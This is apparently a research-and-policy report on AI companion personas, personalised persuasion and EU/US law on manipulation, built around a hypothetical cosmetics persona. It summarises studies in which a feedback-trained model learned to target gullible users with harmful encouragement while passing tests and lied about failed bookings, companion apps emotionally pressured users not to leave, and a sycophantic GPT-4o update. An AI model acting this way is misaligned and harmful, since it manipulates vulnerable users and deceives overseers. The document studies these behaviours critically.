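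Surprisingly, participants randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, became slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who could talk about anything. Keeping a chatbot away from intimate subjects may therefore not prevent dependence.

Knowing that a chatbot is AI may not reduce its influence on personal decisions either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw a constant banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, how sure they were of being right, or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

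Stronger banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably make people less sure of themselves or more willing to apologise, and people still felt just as understood and cared for. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may influence people through those feelings, which a factual warning does not change.

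### Do repeated reminders help or harm?

New York's three-hour reminders and similar rules rest on the idea that users benefit from being reminded that their companion is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that these reminders may be ineffective or even harmful for people who are already isolated. In WisPolitics' *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns against assuming that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

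Reminding people that a persona is artificial could harm them in two ways. The Independent reports that someone who is already upset may feel worse when told they are fundamentally separate from the thing they are confiding in. A reminder may also encourage people to reveal more, according to WUWM (2026), although what they confide does not have the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. If a subscriber tells the AI persona Mara about her divorce because no human is listening, the company still has a record of it.

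Supporters of reminders can reply that some users, like Wongbandue, really are confused and may no longer see the opening notice. A later reminder could also contradict a companion that starts claiming to be human, or give someone a reason to stop after several hours. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and mainly object to sending them without regard to wording and timing.

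Neither argument has much direct evidence. The constant banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was fairly similar to a reminder, and it neither weakened the chatbot's influence nor made participants feel less cared for. But each participant had only one short conversation, with a chatbot they had no relationship with, and the researchers did not measure distress. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a lonely person would respond to a pop-up every three hours for months.

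Laestadius and Campos-Castillo called for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026). A useful trial would randomly vary the reminders shown to people who already use AI companions over several weeks, and measure distress and dependence as well as time in the app. It would also need to include people with cognitive impairments, who may benefit most from reminders but rarely take part in online experiments.

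### Which of the four facts researchers have tested

Of the four facts that a disclosure might reveal about Mara, researchers have tested artificiality most thoroughly, using fixed messages, sales calls, influencers and conversations. They have also tested sponsorship extensively, but mostly with human endorsers and media content. None of these experiments tested the statement "this company created Mara and controls everything she says", which is stronger than "sponsored".

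Participants who learn that an endorser is artificial may work out that it has never used the product, but none of the experiments separates the effect of this conclusion from that of a general dislike of AI. Researchers could do so by showing everyone the same labelled video and telling half of them that Mara has never tried the cream and has no skin.

The evidence on telling people that an AI adapts to them is indirect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a chatbot's instructions, but those instructions did not depend on the participant's personality or mood. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people found messages matched to their personality about as persuasive when they knew that AI had written them as when they did not. The disclosure covered the messages' authorship but not the matching.

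## How a persona is adapted to one person, and how much difference it makes

To tune a persona to one user, a company collects data about the user, infers traits or moods, adjusts the persona, chooses a reply and observes the user's reaction, which gives it more data for the next round. Researchers have built every step of this cycle, though mostly in separate experimental systems.

### From a confession to a tailored reply

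When the subscriber from the earlier example tells Mara that her partner has left and that she looks awful, Mara's owner can store the message with the subscriber's earlier conversations, purchases and message times. The owner can also measure how long she takes to answer, which may show that she hesitates over prices but not over questions about her skin.

A language model does not remember earlier conversations by itself, so the company's software has to supply the relevant facts each time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that did this in two ways. For some participants, a model summarised the previous days' conversations, and the researchers added the summary to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. For others, a model turned survey answers into a description of the person, so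 that "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) notes that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also store facts about users and adapt their answers accordingly.

The subscriber does not have to describe her own character. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) presents a method for inferring from people's past writing what is likely to persuade them. Sensors can add information about mood. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot the heart rate and pupil size of people wearing a virtual-reality headset. They told it to infer each person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals.

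These inferences may be wrong. Wei and colleagues checked that the signals changed the chatbot's replies, but not that it had recognised anyone's emotions correctly. A seller may not mind, because if the replies that Mara's system writes for "lonely" subscribers make this subscriber buy more, Mara's owner profits whether or not the subscriber is lonely.

The company can then change how the persona speaks or what it emphasises. Mara's system prompt could call for a gentle, reassuring tone with one subscriber and a brisk one with another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a home-marketing system that adapts the content instead. The system prompts a language model to think like an estate agent and identify which features might interest a particular buyer. It then scores each feature by combining the buyer's rating with the feature's general appeal, and the model writes a description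 that can emphasise the highest-scoring features.

A company can also generate several replies and send only the most promising. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a model produced at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. Mara's owner could train such a model to predict purchases instead.

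The owner can then use the subscriber's reaction to adapt Mara further. If the subscriber buys a serum after a comforting message, the owner can record this in her profile, which changes Mara only for her. The owner can also retrain the model on the reactions of thousands of subscribers, which changes Mara for everyone.

### Conversations as advertising data

Large AI companies already use conversations to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to select the posts and advertisements they see, starting that December in most countries but not at first in the EU. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation for advertising. A subscriber's acne would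 fall under health, but her loneliness after a breakup might not.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT with US adults using the free version or the cheapest paid one. Under its stated policy, ads would appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them, and advertisers would not see conversations. OpenAI could still use a conversation to choose a relevant ad, and users could turn off personalisation.

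Both announcements concern advertisements that a company shows next to a conversation or elsewhere in its apps. Mara's owner cannot separate the advertisement from the conversation, because Mara's recommendation is part of her reply. The subscriber's message about her breakup could affect which cream Mara suggests, how she describes it and whether she first offers sympathy.

### Tailoring that nobody asked for

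In all the systems described so far, someone decided to adapt the replies to the user. A model can also learn to do this without being instructed to, if a company trains it to win users' approval or keep them talking, because training reinforces whatever behaviour achieves that goal.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on these ratings. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and rewarded the model for giving it. After a few rounds of retraining, the model gave these users the encouragement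 they wanted.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users manipulable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from the background information it received. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The background information implied that the manipulable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify. But the model also learned to target them when the clues were less obvious.

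Such targeting is hard to find by reviewing samples of conversations. If Mara's system manipulated 2% of subscribers, a reviewer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen subscribers would have about a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation. General tests may miss it too, since the model trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

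Williams and colleagues also had trouble preventing the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But with this filter, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking users out of booking instead.

The experiment, from November 2024, used small models, conversations of one or two turns and no real users. Real subscribers might reward harmful advice less often. A related problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of its release because it flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the safeguards against flattery. The update was not known to target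 vulnerable people.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which involved real people, fall between deliberate and unplanned adaptation. The researchers chose to select replies for persuasiveness, but the training determined which replies those were. Selection raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, and that of models from commercial developers by 0.63 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that trained Mara to maximise sales could end up with false claims about its creams that no employee had written.

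### What companions reply when users say goodbye

Many companion apps make more money when people use them longer, through advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of the most downloaded companion apps respond when a user wants to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

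| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

An average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative across the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish, the average was 31.2%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Some described the companion physically holding the user back.

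Many users leave without saying goodbye, so these figures do not mean that a third of all conversations end this way. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish and 23.2% of those on the older chatbot Cleverbot. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to receive such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

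Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more after the other tactics too. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even when the companion had pretended to grab their arm.

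An extra minute or so is a modest effect. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

The apps did not need a psychological profile to do this. The goodbye came after a short conversation on a new account or in a fresh chat, so the companions adapted to the moment rather than the person. Mara's system could also draw on a subscriber's stored memories, for example by mentioning her breakup as she tried to leave. The audit cannot establish whether the companies instructed their companions to discourage departures or the models learned to do so in training.

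### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Experiments on whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive have produced conflicting results, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). One of the best-known results has also changed since publication. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this data, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it.

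That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts can. The researchers originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, says they made a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the uncertainty ranges from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

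Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect much more precisely, because almost 77,000 UK adults took part in their three experiments. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on nine demographic and political facts. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive.

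Personalisation can also make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city, so that nobody had an opinion beforehand. An AI assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation. In some conversations it related its arguments to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and in some it was warm, with praise and emojis. The assistant that did neither was the most persuasive. Either feature alone made it less persuasive, and using both brought no improvement over using neither. In every group, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

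In a very small experiment, a chatbot was more persuasive when it had access to bodily signals. Wei and colleagues had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. Participants moved towards its position in 25 of the 47 conversations in which it received their heart rate and pupil data, and in 12 of the 46 in which it did not. But when the researchers withheld the data, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. That instruction alone might have made the chatbot more persuasive, for example by making it ask fewer questions and state its case more directly.

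In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Depending on the group, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, knew the person's survey answers or had no personal information. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, by about the same amount. In a test on the final day, people whose chatbot had personal information did not accept impossible suggestions more often than those whose chatbot had none.

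Memory did affect how much people revealed. They told the chatbot more about themselves each day, and the amount grew faster when it remembered what they had said before. Participants did not report revealing more, so they may not have noticed. A company like Mara's owner could therefore use a persona with a memory to collect better data for later tuning, even if the memory does not make the persona more persuasive at first.

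### Personalised selling

Persuading someone to buy a product is different from changing their mind about a policy, and there is less evidence on purchases. In an e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots persuaded most people to choose sponsored books. When told to promote those books, the chatbots tailored their descriptions to the reader more often for sponsored books than for others, by 65 percentage points.

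Conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. But that outcome was more strongly associated with criticising the alternatives or describing them dully. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so these are correlations. It may have been easier for a chatbot to personalise its pitch to people who were already interested in the book.

The experiment may also underestimate what a real seller could achieve. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so a chatbot often had to promote a book that did not suit the reader. Mara's owner could choose a cream to suit each person, as well as the words used to promote it. That would make the recommendation more persuasive and could also make it more useful.

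Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier work in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles made them willing to pay or donate more. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

That last finding helps interpret older advertising research. In three field experiments that reached over 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. If a mismatch puts people off, that accounts for part of the difference, and the gain over an ordinary advertisement would be smaller.

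None of these experiments was the most direct test of Mara's chat, which would randomly vary whether a sales chatbot was given personal data and then count real purchases over weeks or months.

### Why the results differ

Some of the effects may be weak because the chatbots had little information about each person. A chatbot can't infer much about what would persuade someone from the fact that she is 34 and employed. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that information about characteristics such as religious belief had stronger effects than a user's previous answer alone. This fits the idea that richer profiles have larger effects, though a simulation cannot confirm it for real customers. A companion that has talked with someone for months would have a far richer profile than any of the experimental chatbots had.

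A chatbot with no stored data about a person still adapts to her, because it responds to what she writes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Some of the difference may come from answering each person's objections, but conversations also gave the models room for more arguments. Experiments that compare chatbots with and without stored data therefore measure only what the data adds to the adaptation that happens in any conversation.

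The topic matters too. In the GPT-4 debates, the advantage over human opponents was clear when people held weak or moderate opinions on the topic, but not when they held strong ones. Few people have strong opinions about serums, so personalisation might work better for Mara than for a political campaign. But personalisation did not help in Yazan and colleagues' study, even though participants had no prior opinions about the flood barriers.

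Their assistant, however, made the personalisation obvious with phrases such as "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the participant's field. An accountant may find it odd when a chatbot explains flood barriers through accounting. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to follow the personalised chatbots' advice after the first day, though this gap later narrowed for the group whose survey answers the chatbot had. Tuning only the timing or warmth of Mara's messages would be harder to notice, and so less likely to cause such resistance.

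Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose tuning makes 2% of Mara's subscribers spend €50 more a month and has no effect on the rest. The average increase would be €1 per subscriber, which an experiment with a few hundred people would probably fail to detect. The manipulation that Williams and colleagues found would have the same pattern, because their model did not manipulate most users.

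A small effect spread evenly can also matter. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates that matching the style of advertisements to personality would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. This estimate comes from a simulation based on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, not on votes or purchases.

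### Warning people that a message is tailored to them

Labels that only disclose the use of AI leave out this adaptation. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning about the tailoring itself. The participants were people in the UK who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, a trait related to curiosity and interest in new ideas. A language model had rated 1,552 political Facebook advertisements by how much their wording would appeal to people with high or low openness.

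Each participant read 15 advertisements and rated how persuasive they were on a five-point scale. Ten of the advertisements matched the participant's personality. A pop-up appeared over five of those ten and stayed until the participant closed it. In two of the three studies, the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

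| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements | Effect of the warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 points | −0.026 points | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 points | −0.033 points | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 points | −0.063 points | 37% |

Matching advertisements were more persuasive in all three studies, and most of their advantage remained when people saw the warning. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and only narrowly.

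Carrella and colleagues go further and conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect. They counted any change of less than 0.126 points as practically zero. That is small on a five-point scale, but it is more than half of the matching advertisements' advantage in every study, so a warning that halved the advantage would also count as having no meaningful effect. The results are stronger evidence that warnings do not eliminate the advantage than that they do nothing.

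The warning may have failed because participants knew that the researchers had learned their personality from surveys they had answered voluntarily, which may have seemed less intrusive than secret profiling. Some may also have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since a message that suits one's personality sounds like a good thing. The researchers measured only ratings, so the warning could still have made people less likely to click on or share an advertisement.

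Another approach is to teach people to recognise tailoring. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* tested this by giving people information about their own personality before they saw advertisements. According to Carrella and colleagues, this made people better at detecting which advertisements targeted them. The study did not measure whether it also made the advertisements less persuasive.

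Wei and colleagues provide a first indication of how disclosure affects people in conversation with a chatbot. Halfway through the session, they told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had these signals than when it didn't. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points. The researchers found no clear evidence that the signals influenced participants' opinions less after the disclosure, but with 24 participants they could easily have missed such a change. Everyone also had the disclosed conversations last, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could explain the smaller difference in ratings.

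Carrella and colleagues mentioned a tailored style in their pop-up but not the advertiser's goal. A warning in Mara's chat could add that the system had used the subscriber's messages about her breakup to time an offer. This warning might have a stronger effect, as disclosing a political chatbot's instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but researchers would have to test whether it affects purchases.

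Such a warning would also have to appear with the reply it describes. After the disclosure in Wei and colleagues' experiment, participants had one conversation in which the chatbot received their signals and one in which it did not, without being told which was which. A general notice that Mara "may personalise her replies" would likewise leave subscribers unsure whether any given recommendation was personalised.

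## Laws that limit manipulation even when the persona is disclosed

A company that discloses that its persona is artificial can still break the law through what the persona does to users. Recital 137 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, states that meeting the transparency duties in Article 50 does not make an AI system or its output lawful. The European Commission notes that a system subject to these duties may still fall under the practices prohibited by Article 5. Consumer and data protection law also apply.

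These laws differ in what a regulator has to prove. To compare them, suppose a man in Munich has subscribed to Mara's chat for eight months. One Friday evening he writes that he has no plans for the weekend and is going to bed. The system infers from this that he is lonely. Mara replies that she will miss him, then offers a €120 bundle of creams for "a weekend of looking after yourself", and he buys it. The chat has a clear AI notice, names the company behind Mara and labels the offer as advertising. But the company has not told him that the system inferred his loneliness and used it to time the offer.

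### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits providers from supplying, and deployers from using, an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

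The main guidance, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, is not binding. It describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine a person's free choice, often by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities or the person's situation. One example is a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. A system may learn to manipulate from training data or human feedback, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target gullible users. However, the European Commission does not count incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

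In the Commission's examples, a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to support them, uses lawful persuasion, while one that secretly infers emotions and offers higher-priced products when people are most likely to buy uses manipulation. Mara's system is closer to the second, although her owner charges its usual price. Unlike the Act's notice duty for emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(a) also applies when a system infers someone's loneliness from text.

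Mara's owner could point to its AI notice and advertising label. The European Commission considers that such disclosures reduce the risk of deception, but warns in a footnote that deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour despite a notice. The ban can also apply when people know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot resist.

Regulators normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by its effect on an average member of the group it targets, but the Commission allows them to consider its effect on a specific person when the manipulation is highly personalised. A regulator could therefore examine what Mara's system did with this man's messages, which is harder under tests that use a typical consumer. The regulator would still need evidence that the message substantially impaired his decision, and the company could cite experiments in which tuning had small average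 effects.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's examples involving chatbots and companions show how much depends on it:

| The Commission's example | Can Article 5 prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| A companion app uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour | Yes |
| A companion is human-like and emotionally responsive, so people use it more, but it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence | No |
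| A chatbot exploits users' emotional dependency in advertisements to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions | Yes |
| A well-being chatbot leads some users to exercise dangerously, although its provider did not intend this | Yes, if the provider took no appropriate precautions |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which causes them temporary discomfort | No |

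Significant harm is the hardest element to prove against Mara's owner. A single €120 purchase would almost certainly not be enough. If the man bought a bundle every week for a year, he would spend €6,240, which could be significant for someone with a low income. The number of people a system affects also counts, but the effect on each person must still be material. The company could not be liable under this ban just because 10,000 subscribers had each bought one bundle they could afford.

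A regulator could instead try to show that Mara had made him emotionally dependent. The company would probably reply that he was already lonely. The European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control. But the company's argument would be weaker if the system had recorded his loneliness before making the offer.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A cosmetics group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, compared with €60 million for breaking Article 50. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, which would help Mara's owner in a borderline case.

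### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must also distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not need to show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

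Vulnerability is the hardest element to establish here. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. A regulator would therefore have to bring the Munich subscriber's case under Article 5(1)(a), unless he had another vulnerability that qualified. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt, for example, can count as a specific economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) might apply if he had told Mara that he had lost his job and the system had exploited his money worries.

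The law is also more likely to apply if the user is 15, or is 76 and has cognitive decline. The Commission's examples include a human-like system that fosters unhealthy emotional attachment in children, one that uses older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them expensive medical treatments, and a therapeutic chatbot that persuades people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Harm that might be tolerable for most adults can count as significant for people in these groups, but a regulator still has to prove significant harm.

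### Aggressive selling under EU consumer law

The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, unlike the AI Act, has no threshold of significant harm. The directive prohibits aggressive practices as well as misleading ones. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and leads them to a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The practice need only be likely to have these effects.

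Mara's message does not fit harassment or coercion well, so a regulator would probably have to prove undue influence. Under the directive, this means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The company arguably has such power because it knows what the man has confided over eight months and he values Mara's companionship. But he can close the chat at any time, and he does not depend on the company for anything else.

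Pressure is the hardest element to prove. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that having customers sign a phone contract while the courier waited was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier's behaviour put them under pressure. "I'll miss you", followed by an offer, may be too mild to count as pressure. The case would be stronger if Mara kept returning to the offer after he refused, or wrote that she would feel abandoned if he didn't buy.

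Regulators also have to consider the timing and persistence of a practice, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement could more easily meet that test than a weekend without plans. A company that designed its system to identify lonely subscribers would have a weak defence if it denied knowing about a subscriber's situation because no employee had read his messages.

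The directive's extra protection for vulnerable consumers may not help him either, because it mentions infirmity, age and credulity but not loneliness.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon replace the directive. The European Commission announced its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would move most of the directive's rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly 20 new duties for digital commerce. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. The regulation would apply from 12 months after it enters into force, so it is unlikely to affect Mara's owner before 2028.

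The new definition of vulnerability could include the subscriber because, besides disability, age and credulity, it would cover "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from someone's circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. A regulator would still have to show that the subscriber's loneliness was serious enough to impair his judgement.

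Sibony and colleagues also note that the proposal, like earlier interpretations of the directive, treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This matters for companions that try to stop people leaving. If Mara's message had only persuaded him to keep chatting, the company could not defend itself by showing that he bought nothing.

Article 10 would prohibit every trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The current ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. It is unclear whether a sentence Mara writes is part of an "interface", since the term more naturally describes buttons, menus and screens. But the proposal includes a blacklist of deceptive designs that the Commission could expand without new legislation. It might eventually add manipulative replies to users who say goodbye, which De Freitas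 and colleagues found in several companion apps.

The proposal has a significant gap on personalised advertising. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health information. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 omits. The offer to the Munich subscriber closely resembles the advertising that the broader ban targeted. A year earlier, European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* had gone further, listing AI companions with advertising models that encourage addiction among the practices that clearly should be banned.

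The proposal also addresses addictive features. It and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. Consumers could switch such features off, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, but a lonely subscriber may be the least likely to do so. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but criticises it for leaving too much responsibility with users.

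The Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. For the cosmetics group with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €120 million.

### Profiling, consent and the Replika decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, when the company uses the man's messages to infer that he is lonely. This is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, health or behaviour. The GDPR applies even if the inference is wrong, and a regulator does not have to prove that the profiling influenced him or caused harm.

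Profiling is legal if the company has a valid legal basis and explains the processing to the user. Remembering earlier conversations may be necessary to provide the companion the user subscribed to, but using them to time an offer is not, so the company would need another basis for that. It could ask for consent, which must be free, specific and informed. A general agreement to "personalised replies" would hardly cover sales offers timed to the user's loneliness.

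The company might instead claim a legitimate interest in marketing, which the GDPR allows unless the person's interests are more important. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected that basis for Meta's personalised advertising and held that Meta needed users' consent. Meta's advertising drew on extensive data about people's activity outside its social network. Mara's owner uses only conversations from its own service, but these may be more intimate. Even with a valid interest, it would have to stop profiling the subscriber for direct marketing as soon as he objected. The GDPR's duty to inform him matters because he may not otherwise know that there is anything to object to.

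The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sex life. The company would normally need explicit consent to use such data for marketing. The hardest part is proving that the inferred loneliness belongs in this category. Loneliness isn't on the GDPR's list, but the Court of Justice has held that information may also count if someone can deduce sensitive facts from it. If the man had told Mara that he was depressed, or the system had labelled him depressed, a regulator could argue that the company was processing health data. It is less clear whether an inference that he was lonely one evening would count.

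The company is in a weaker position under the GDPR than under the other laws because it must be able to show that it complies. A regulator can demand its records and ask which legal basis it chose for each use of the messages.

The best-known case against an AI companion company is the Italian data protection authority's action against Luka, the maker of Replika. In February 2023, the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing at the time of the 2023 order, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no system for checking users' ages. It also opened a separate investigation into how the company trained the model behind Replika.

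The authority did not fine Luka for making users emotionally attached, so the decision leaves open whether a company may profile lonely adults through an AI companion if it has a proper legal basis and explains the profiling clearly. But Luka had to meet its other duties even though Replika's users knew they were talking to an AI.

### The FTC's test for unfair practices

Suppose a subscriber in Los Angeles has the same conversation with Mara and pays $120. If the company had disclosed everything needed to keep the offer from being misleading, the FTC could not easily call it deceptive. But Section 5 of the FTC Act also prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

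The injury is usually lost money or a risk to health or safety. The FTC explained in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, but that a small loss can be substantial if many people suffer it. If 50,000 subscribers each spent $120 because of such messages, the total would be $6 million. Not all of this would be a loss, since the subscribers received creams and some would have bought them anyway. The FTC's test is easier to meet in this respect than the AI Act's, which requires a material effect on each person.

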